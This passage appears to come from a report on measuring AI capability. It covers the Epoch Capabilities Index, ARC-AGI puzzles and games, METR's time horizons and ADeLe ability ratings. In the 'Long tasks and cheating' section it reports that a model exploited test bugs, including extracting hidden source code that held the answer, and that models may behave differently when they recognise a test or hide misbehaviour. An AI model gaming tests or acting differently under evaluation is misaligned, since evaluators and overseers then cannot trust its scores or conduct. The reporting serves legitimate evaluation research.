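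A third explanation is model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size. When he modeled size separately, that factor disappeared, and his estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the usual scaling-law methods did. If this holds more widely, a general score may partly reflect how much the developer spent on the model.

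This matters for theory of mind, because none of the 38 benchmarks in the original fit specifically tests it. If there is one deep ability, a model with a high ECI should be good at working out what people believe, but if the abilities are separate, we can learn little about that from its ECI.

### The frontier in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, had the highest score in the table that Epoch AI published on 2 September 2026, at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) were so close that their order is uncertain.

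The intervals are much wider for some early models. GPT-4, as released in March 2023, has a value of 126.2 and an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from the same spring, has an interval from 33 to 72. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because Epoch fixed their values. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, while non-reasoning models have risen by 6. If we use the two fixed models to convert between scales, Ho and colleagues' earlier rate of 0.55 units a year on the old scale is about 13 points a year on the present one.

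By November 2026 the top value had reached 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's figures. That is an apparent rise of 11.5 points in five months, about twice the earlier pace, but some of it could come from changes to the index. Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, which can move old scores. Globaia's chart puts GPT-4 at 122, about four points lower than in the September table.

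### Adding people and more axes

The index does not include people, but an extension from August 2026 adds nine groups of them, ranging from the average human to committees of experts in a field and including two groups of high-school students. Each group gets an ability estimate from its scores, as a model does.

A single scale describes people poorly. STEM graduates solve 98% of ARC-AGI's puzzles, but highly skilled people from other fields score only 22% on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions from NIST's analysis, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many language models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both people and models, and the one-axis version of the extension had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

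The full version gives each test-taker four abilities, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The program adds up the weighted abilities, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and puts the result through the same S-shaped curve. The curve starts at chance level instead of zero. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one.

Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the program settled on different sets of abilities. The builders of the extension got one set of axes only after adding two assumptions:

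- Experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members.
- Each new model in a family is probably better than the one before it, by more if more time has passed. The data can overrule this.

Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution that fits the scores equally well. It puts the human groups much lower on one axis and moves 18 older or smaller models. The four axes predicted left-out scores far better than a single axis, and most of the improvement remained without the two assumptions. These results are good evidence that a single number loses information, but weaker evidence for exactly where people fall on each axis.

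| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Where the best models stood in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology and chemistry questions, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, including coding and paid remote work | About level with skilled generalists |
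| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Below people, but no recent model had taken the tests |

Every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups on the science axis, including models that nobody would trust to do research. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmarks test knowledge of facts from an entire field. On one of the chemistry sets, a chemist with a doctorate scores only 43%, while the best model scores 81%.

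The two solutions differ most on the agentic axis. In the six majority runs, models would pass committees of experts by the middle of 2027 if recent trends continue. In the other four, models are already close to passing every human group. The solutions also differ on fluid intelligence, where the minority solution puts the best models below the average person. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2.

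Some of the human scores come from very few people. The average human score on the visual physics test comes from three volunteers. On the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the skilled generalist score of 40% comes from one doctoral student in computer science who didn't much like mathematics. The expert score of 90% comes from a person who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. We would need scores from far more people before we could trust the gaps between the human groups.

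### Whether the intervals mean anything

Statements about the pace of progress depend on the size of the gaps between models. If capability rises by 14 points a year, we would like the step from 130 to 144 to be as large an improvement as the step from 150 to 164. A scale on which equal differences stand for equal amounts, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, is called an interval scale. Finishing positions in a race don't form an interval scale, because first and second may be a metre apart while second and third are a hundred metres apart.

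In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. His first objection to the ECI is about its link function, the curve that converts differences in capability into scores. Nobody observes capability directly, so the choice of curve determines how large each gap turns out to be.

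Under Epoch's curve, the step from model P to model Q equals the step from Q to model R, because the odds rise ninefold each time. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the same scores would put the models in the same order, but the step from Q to R would be a quarter larger than the step from P to Q. This is because Q beats P by 40 percentage points on the easy test, while R beats Q by 50 on the hard one.

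Epoch's S-curve fits the data no better than a straight line with cut-off ends. Ho and colleagues found that the S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%. Lewis accepts that switching between such curves would mostly change the small gaps between neighbouring models, without altering the broad picture.

But a chart can look sensible even when the intervals on its scale aren't meaningful. Lewis notes that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks would look similar. Ranks are still a poor measure of progress, because the same improvement raises the top rank by one if a company releases it in a single model and by a hundred if the company releases it in a hundred small steps.

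He thinks the ECI has a milder form of this problem because people design benchmarks around current models. A test that every existing model fails or passes attracts little interest, so new tests tend to be at a difficulty that tells the newest models apart. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became sensitive to ever smaller differences, scores could keep rising at the usual rate. The slopes in the formula are supposed to correct for this, but they work only if the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. That means going from 50% to 90% must always represent the same gain as going from 90% to about 99%, whether the test is about chemistry or computer code.

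Without that assumption, the scores can only rank the models. Psychologists use Mokken scaling in this case. The Rasch model, at the other extreme, requires every item to have the same slope. A given gain in ability then multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every item, so the intervals between scores have an exact meaning. Lewis replies that even this would only measure how well an AI model answers benchmark questions. Twice the odds of solving a mathematics problem need not mean twice the mathematical ability.

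His argument is strongest against claims about the shape of progress. Arena's ratings are logarithms of strengths, and ECI points can be read the same way. As one reader pointed out in reply to Lewis, a steady gain in points is then exponential growth in the underlying strengths. Both descriptions predict the same scores, so the index cannot show whether capability grows linearly or exponentially.

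Intervals on the scale do, however, predict differences in benchmark scores. A model at 145.4 should score 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A gain of 14 points, about a year's progress, should raise its scores to 75% on WeirdML and 95% on ARC-AGI. Anyone can check such predictions on models that were not used in the fit. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number, and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores. Those scores may be enough for a buyer whose work resembles one of the benchmarks. Judging how useful or dangerous a model is requires other evidence.

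Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but many users had felt that the earlier improvement was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of these gaps are mostly products of the statistical assumptions, so there is no reason they should match anyone's impressions.

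### The acceleration of 2024

The dispute affects how to interpret Epoch AI's report that the top score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Lewis suspects that part of the speedup comes from a change in the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, and they concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at.

A change in the mix of benchmarks can by itself make an index rise faster. Suppose a new model gains 10 points in reasoning and 2 in factual knowledge. If the index weights both equally, it rises by 6 points. If new benchmarks increase the weight of reasoning to three quarters, the same gains raise the index by 8.

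Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. WeirdML, a single test with a low slope, shows no acceleration, which also fits his account. He calls the evidence far from conclusive. Steeper slopes are not a problem if the formula estimates them correctly, and the older benchmarks may only seem to have shallower slopes because most of the models tested are too good for them.

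Ho and colleagues' own checks don't settle the question either. They dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times and got yearly rates mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units, close to their main estimate of 0.55, so no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the trend. But random dropping leaves the balance of subjects roughly unchanged, and Lewis's worry is about that balance. They also compared benchmarks that AI companies publish results on with benchmarks they don't. Capability was only 0.12 units higher on the published ones, less than three months' progress, and the difference could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that companies have simply trained for the tests, but it doesn't show whether the tests as a whole have moved toward what newer models do well.

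Apparent accelerations also call for caution because the detection method can raise false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with a constant rate of progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A better test would run every model on one balanced set of benchmarks, hard enough for the newest models and easy enough for the oldest. Such a set is difficult to build because benchmarks saturate.

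### What can be said from the order alone

Even if Lewis is right about intervals, the order of the models supports some useful comparisons, such as how long competitors take to catch up. GPT-5, which scores 150, came out on 7 August 2025. In Epoch AI's table, the first model from a Chinese company to pass it was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which scores 150.9 and came out eight months later, on 7 April 2026. Stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change that lag, because it depends only on the order of the models and their release dates. The exact catch-up date is in some doubt, because GLM-5.1's uncertainty range extends down to 149.3.

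The ranking is most reliable when one model is better at nearly everything. When two models have different strengths, their ranking depends on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose a second model gains 3 points in reasoning and 10 in factual knowledge. With equal weights, its average gain is 6.5 points, ahead of the 6 points for the model in the earlier example, but with three quarters of the weight on reasoning, it falls behind, with 4.75 points to the first model's 8.

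## ARC-AGI and METR's time horizon: scoring systems against people

ARC-AGI and METR's time horizon have measured AI systems against people from the start. Arena and the Epoch Capabilities Index rank language models against one another, though a later extension added people to the Epoch index. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks whose makers keep a puzzle only if people can solve it. In the latest version, a system's score also depends on how many moves people needed. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do a task and uses that time as the measure of the task's difficulty.

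### Puzzles that people can solve

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. A puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by making each object fall to the bottom. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes no language or schooling, only basics such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

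Two people tried the private puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and scored 97% and 98%, but two people are too few for a reliable baseline. A later study, *H-ARC* (2024), had about ten people recruited online try each public puzzle. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one person found the solution. The best AI systems scored about 34% in early 2024. At the end of that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when using an estimated $20,000 of computing per puzzle.

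*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons for replacing the first version. Together, entrants in the 2020 competition had solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. The organisers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and given out roughly 10,000 scores, each of which could reveal a little about the puzzles.

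For the second version of ARC-AGI, 407 people attempted candidate puzzles between November 2024 and May 2025. A puzzle went forward only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. Two to ten people tried each puzzle in the final sets, and at least two solved it.

The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore describes the whole panel. The average person does much worse, and people often quote a figure of about 60%. Chollet and colleagues give three figures. People solved 62% of the test grids they attempted across all the candidate puzzles, and 66% across the puzzles that were selected. Averaging the success rates of the individual puzzles gives 75%. The 66% and 75% figures can differ because different numbers of people tried each puzzle. Suppose ten people try puzzle A and four solve it, while two people try puzzle B and both solve it.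 They succeed in 6 of 12 attempts, or 50%, but the average of the two puzzles' success rates is 70%.

The admission rule also lets through some puzzles that most people fail. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 62%.

In May 2025, the best models scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that by the end of the year Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% and a system built around Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%.

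ARC Prize suspected that contamination explained part of this rise. Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Keeping puzzles private does little to prevent contamination if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent and attempt millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether any developer had done this on purpose, or how much it had helped.

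### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the foundation's competition (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so training on imitations of the public games should help less.

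The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

About ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players completed one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 completed another. Across all 25 public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution.

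A system's score on a level compares its number of moves with the human number:

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

The human baseline is the median number of moves among players who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 and the system takes 20 moves, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, the formula gives 1%, though ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that complete a level by trying everything. A system that needs fewer moves than the baseline can score above 100% on a level, but the score is capped so that one lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the result.

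Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose a system matches people on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many moves as they do on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5.

| Level | Weight | Level score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 100% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 25% | 6.7% |
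| 5 | 5/15 | 0% | 0% |

The system scores about 32% for the game, although it completed four of its five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so an average person would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize at first used an even stricter standard, the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median because one lucky early choice could set a number of moves that later players had no fair chance of matching.

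Progress on the private games was fast.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

### One model, two scores

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes from the harness. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows long.

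OpenAI had already shown how much this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol played badly on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again. The harness also cut off the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found the same effect in its own runs with Astra.

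| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures also come from different effort settings. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter raises Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. Astra scores higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

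When OpenAI announced Astra, it gave the model's score as 99.9%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web describes how many people then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, and admits that it did the same in its first report. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

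Astra's score with the standard harness is the better guide to which model is stronger, because that harness is the same for every developer's model. The adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. It is arguably also fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. The 99.9% score applies only to Astra with that harness, at that effort setting, on those games.

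A harness can also contain its designers' solutions. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different game. The foundation released a harness that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them can mean. The makers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their harness, against its official 30.16%. Part of that higher score may be due to the people who wrote the harness.

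On the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after AI systems could finish the games, and it now acknowledges that Astra has passed them. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

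### Measuring difficulty in human hours

ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, which exist only in games, while METR uses time, which can describe the difficulty of many kinds of work. Its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four. The AI system then attempts each task six times.

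Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve has the same S-shape as Arena's and Epoch's:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fraction inside the brackets is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Two invented systems with that slope would perform as follows.

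| Task length for people | System with a 1-hour horizon | System with a 2-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |

METR finds the horizon and slope that best fit the successes and failures. From these, it can also calculate the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, which is only 15 minutes for the first system.

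A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

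The human times are uncertain. METR thinks they probably overstate how long an expert would take at work, because its contractors don't know the project they are working on. A two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. But leaving out failed attempts makes the times too short. If one person finishes in two hours and two others give up, METR records two hours.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the effect of these problems. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time it takes for the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number doesn't affect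 it. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale aren't necessarily equally hard for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A system therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

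METR's time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

### Long tasks and cheating

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. With the curve from the example, a system with a 30-hour horizon should succeed on 65% of 16-hour tasks and one with a 60-hour horizon on 79%, an expected difference of less than one success over five tasks. Few of the long tasks have measured human times, because hiring skilled people for days is expensive and many attempts fail. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

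METR (2026) ran into this limit when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

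| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The other two treatments are also unsatisfactory, because a system that cheats has not shown that it can do the work but might have been able to do it honestly. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

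A system may also recognise that it is taking a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR saw substantial signs of this in Sol. Testers use a score to predict what a system will do elsewhere, and the prediction can fail if the system behaves differently during the test, for example by following rules more carefully or hiding a dangerous skill. Success without cheating still shows that the system can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, and good conduct during the test is weaker evidence of good conduct afterwards. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, but it warns that if later models appear to misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. Adding more test items doesn't solve the problem, because the system may recognise those as tests too.

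In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve exponentially on tasks with results a program can check.

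Tasks whose answers a program can check are the easiest to train models on by trial and error and the easiest to put in a benchmark, so scores may rise faster than usefulness in ordinary work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has happened. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR already says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI systems do worse on messy ones. Naam's data are a stronger objection to forecasts that use the horizon to measure performance in jobs than to its use as a measure of performance on METR's tasks.

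### What a sound human baseline needs

In a 2025 position paper, Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough for reliable comparisons. The paper includes a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline. ARC-AGI-3 and METR's suite document their methods better than most, but those methods are very different.

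| | ARC-AGI-3 | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Members of the public | Professionals with about five years' experience on average |
| People per item | About ten | Varies, with no reliable human time for some tasks |
| Instructions | No rules or goal, the same as for AI | Generally the same as for AI, as fast as possible |
| Tools | The game's controls | Generally the same as for AI |
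| Human result used | Median moves of those who completed the level | Geometric mean of successful times |

The people a system is compared with should suit the claim being made. ARC Prize wants to show that its games are easy for ordinary people, so it was right not to recruit expert puzzle-solvers. But its testers were people who could spend 90 minutes at a centre in San Francisco, and they may not represent people elsewhere. METR needs professionals because most people couldn't do its tasks however much time they had.

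The number of people needed depends on whether the claim is about one item or the whole test. If six out of ten people complete a game, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. An average over dozens of games is much more precise, if the players resemble the people the claim is about.

Pay affects how hard people try. ARC Prize paid its game testers $115–140 per session plus $5 for each game they completed. A few testers rushed, giving up on hard games to look for easy ones, and ARC Prize excluded their sessions. Without the bonus, they might have had less reason to skip games, but others might have tried less hard.

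People and models also need similar tools and instructions. Their scores are not comparable if only the model can take notes, if the model loses its reasoning after every move, or if only the model knows that extra moves lose points. OpenAI points out that models playing ARC-AGI-3 are not told how ARC Prize will score them.

The report should also state what counted as an attempt. For ARC-AGI-2, any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds counted. For ARC-AGI-3, the player had to make more than 30 moves, so someone who gave up after 20 did not count as a failure. The second rule gives people a higher success rate than the first would.

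The same choices matter in a test of theory of mind. Suppose online workers earn a fixed fee per story and answer 85% of false-belief questions correctly because some of them skim the text. A model that scores 95% does better, but perhaps only because of the skimming. With control questions and a bonus for correct answers, the workers might score 98%, which would put the same model below the human baseline.

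## ADeLe: rating tasks by the abilities they demand, including mind modelling

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) describes the difficulty of a task with 18 numbers, whereas METR uses one, the time people need to do the task. Most of the 18 describe how much the task requires of a particular ability, such as mind modelling, which is close to theory of mind. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026.

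ADeLe was designed to predict whether a system will get a particular item right, and to explain why. An average score helps little with either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from the mathematics competition AIME, but that figure gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest. It is also a poor guide to how the model will do on other mathematics tests.

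### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues rate tasks on 18 dimensions. They adapted the cognitive ones from an earlier list based on research into people, animals and AI.

| Kind | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
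| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; formal sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the item is); volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

Each dimension has a rubric with levels from 0 to 5+ and three example items per level. Level 0 means that an item doesn't need the ability. In the rubric for spatial reasoning, copying text from one document to another is at level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is at level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is at level 5. For most fields of knowledge, the levels follow the school system, from primary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

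The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* defines mind modelling as including reasoning about "how the beliefs, desires, intentions, and emotions of multiple other agents might interact". Zhou and colleagues say the Sally-Anne story may be at level 4 for mind modelling but level 0 for quantitative reasoning, since it involves no numbers. A puzzle that combines statements such as "all A are B" and "no C are D" may be at level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for mind modelling.

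Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. They compared some of these with human ratings and found close enough agreement to rely on the model for the rest.

About a third of the items come from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subject areas. Others come from law-school and civil-service exams, chemistry tasks, mathematics competitions, medical calculations and questions about dates. None of the 20 benchmarks is a dedicated test of theory of mind, so the mind-modelling scores depend on items that happen to require some understanding of other people, such as a question about a character in a reading passage.

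Volume and atypicality help to separate lack of ability from other reasons for success or failure. Volume matters because a system can fail a long item made up of easy steps. If it gets each of ten simple additions right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Atypicality is a check on contamination, because a system may remember the answer to a common item. Zhou and colleagues also calculate a nineteenth score, unguessability, from the number of answer options. It is 75% for a question with four options, because a random guess would be wrong three times in four.

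### From ratings to ability scores

To find a system's mind-modelling score, the program first selects the items whose mind-modelling rating is the highest of their 18 ratings. This is meant to exclude items the system fails for other reasons, such as not knowing enough chemistry. The program then calculates the system's success rate at each mind-modelling level and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve, but with an estimated difficulty instead of a rated level. The ability score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Here is an invented system with an ability of 3.5 and a slope of 1.5.

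| Mind-modelling level of the items | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 5 | 10% |

Repeating this for all 18 dimensions gives the system's ability profile, which a tester can compare with the demands of a new item. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the system to fail, probably because the item demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only reached level 2.

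A system's scores do not change when other systems enter the comparison, because they depend only on that system's own answers and the ratings of the items. On Epoch's index, adding a model can change the values of the others. The choice of models can also affect how many abilities there seem to be. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues mention two earlier studies that looked for common factors in language models' benchmark scores, one of which found three factors and the other one.

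ADeLe scores can still change for other reasons, such as new items, a revised rubric or a different annotator.

### What the ratings reveal about benchmarks and models

Zhou and colleagues found two common faults in existing benchmarks. Some items demand abilities that the benchmark isn't supposed to test, and some benchmarks cover too few levels of the ability they are supposed to test. For example, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a test of logical reasoning may also depend heavily on specialised knowledge. (Microsoft took part in the research and helped fund it.)

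Differences in how demanding the tests are can also explain why some studies report that language models reason well and others that they can't reason at all. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. It is therefore more useful to ask what level of reasoning a model can handle than whether it can reason.

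To predict success on new items, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each system. It learns from the system's past results which combinations of demand levels lead to failure. Microsoft reports that the assessors are about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeed. If a system gets 80% of items right, always predicting success is 80% accurate.

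The comparison with other prediction methods is more informative. Zhou and colleagues also tried assessors based on embeddings (numerical summaries of an item's text) and language models trained to make the predictions. The assessors that used demand levels did better, especially on tasks and benchmarks not in the training data. This is good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes items hard for language models. It is weaker evidence for the ability scores, because the assessors don't use them. It also doesn't show that the mind-modelling ratings are right, since most of the items test other things.

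The paper profiles 15 models from three families. Scores for knowledge depend mostly on a model's size, with smaller gains as models grow. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 score higher on logical and quantitative reasoning, learning and abstraction, and mind modelling. Zhou and colleagues call the improvement in mind modelling perhaps surprising. A plausible explanation is that answering a question about a false belief requires keeping track of who saw what and when, and writing out the steps may help.

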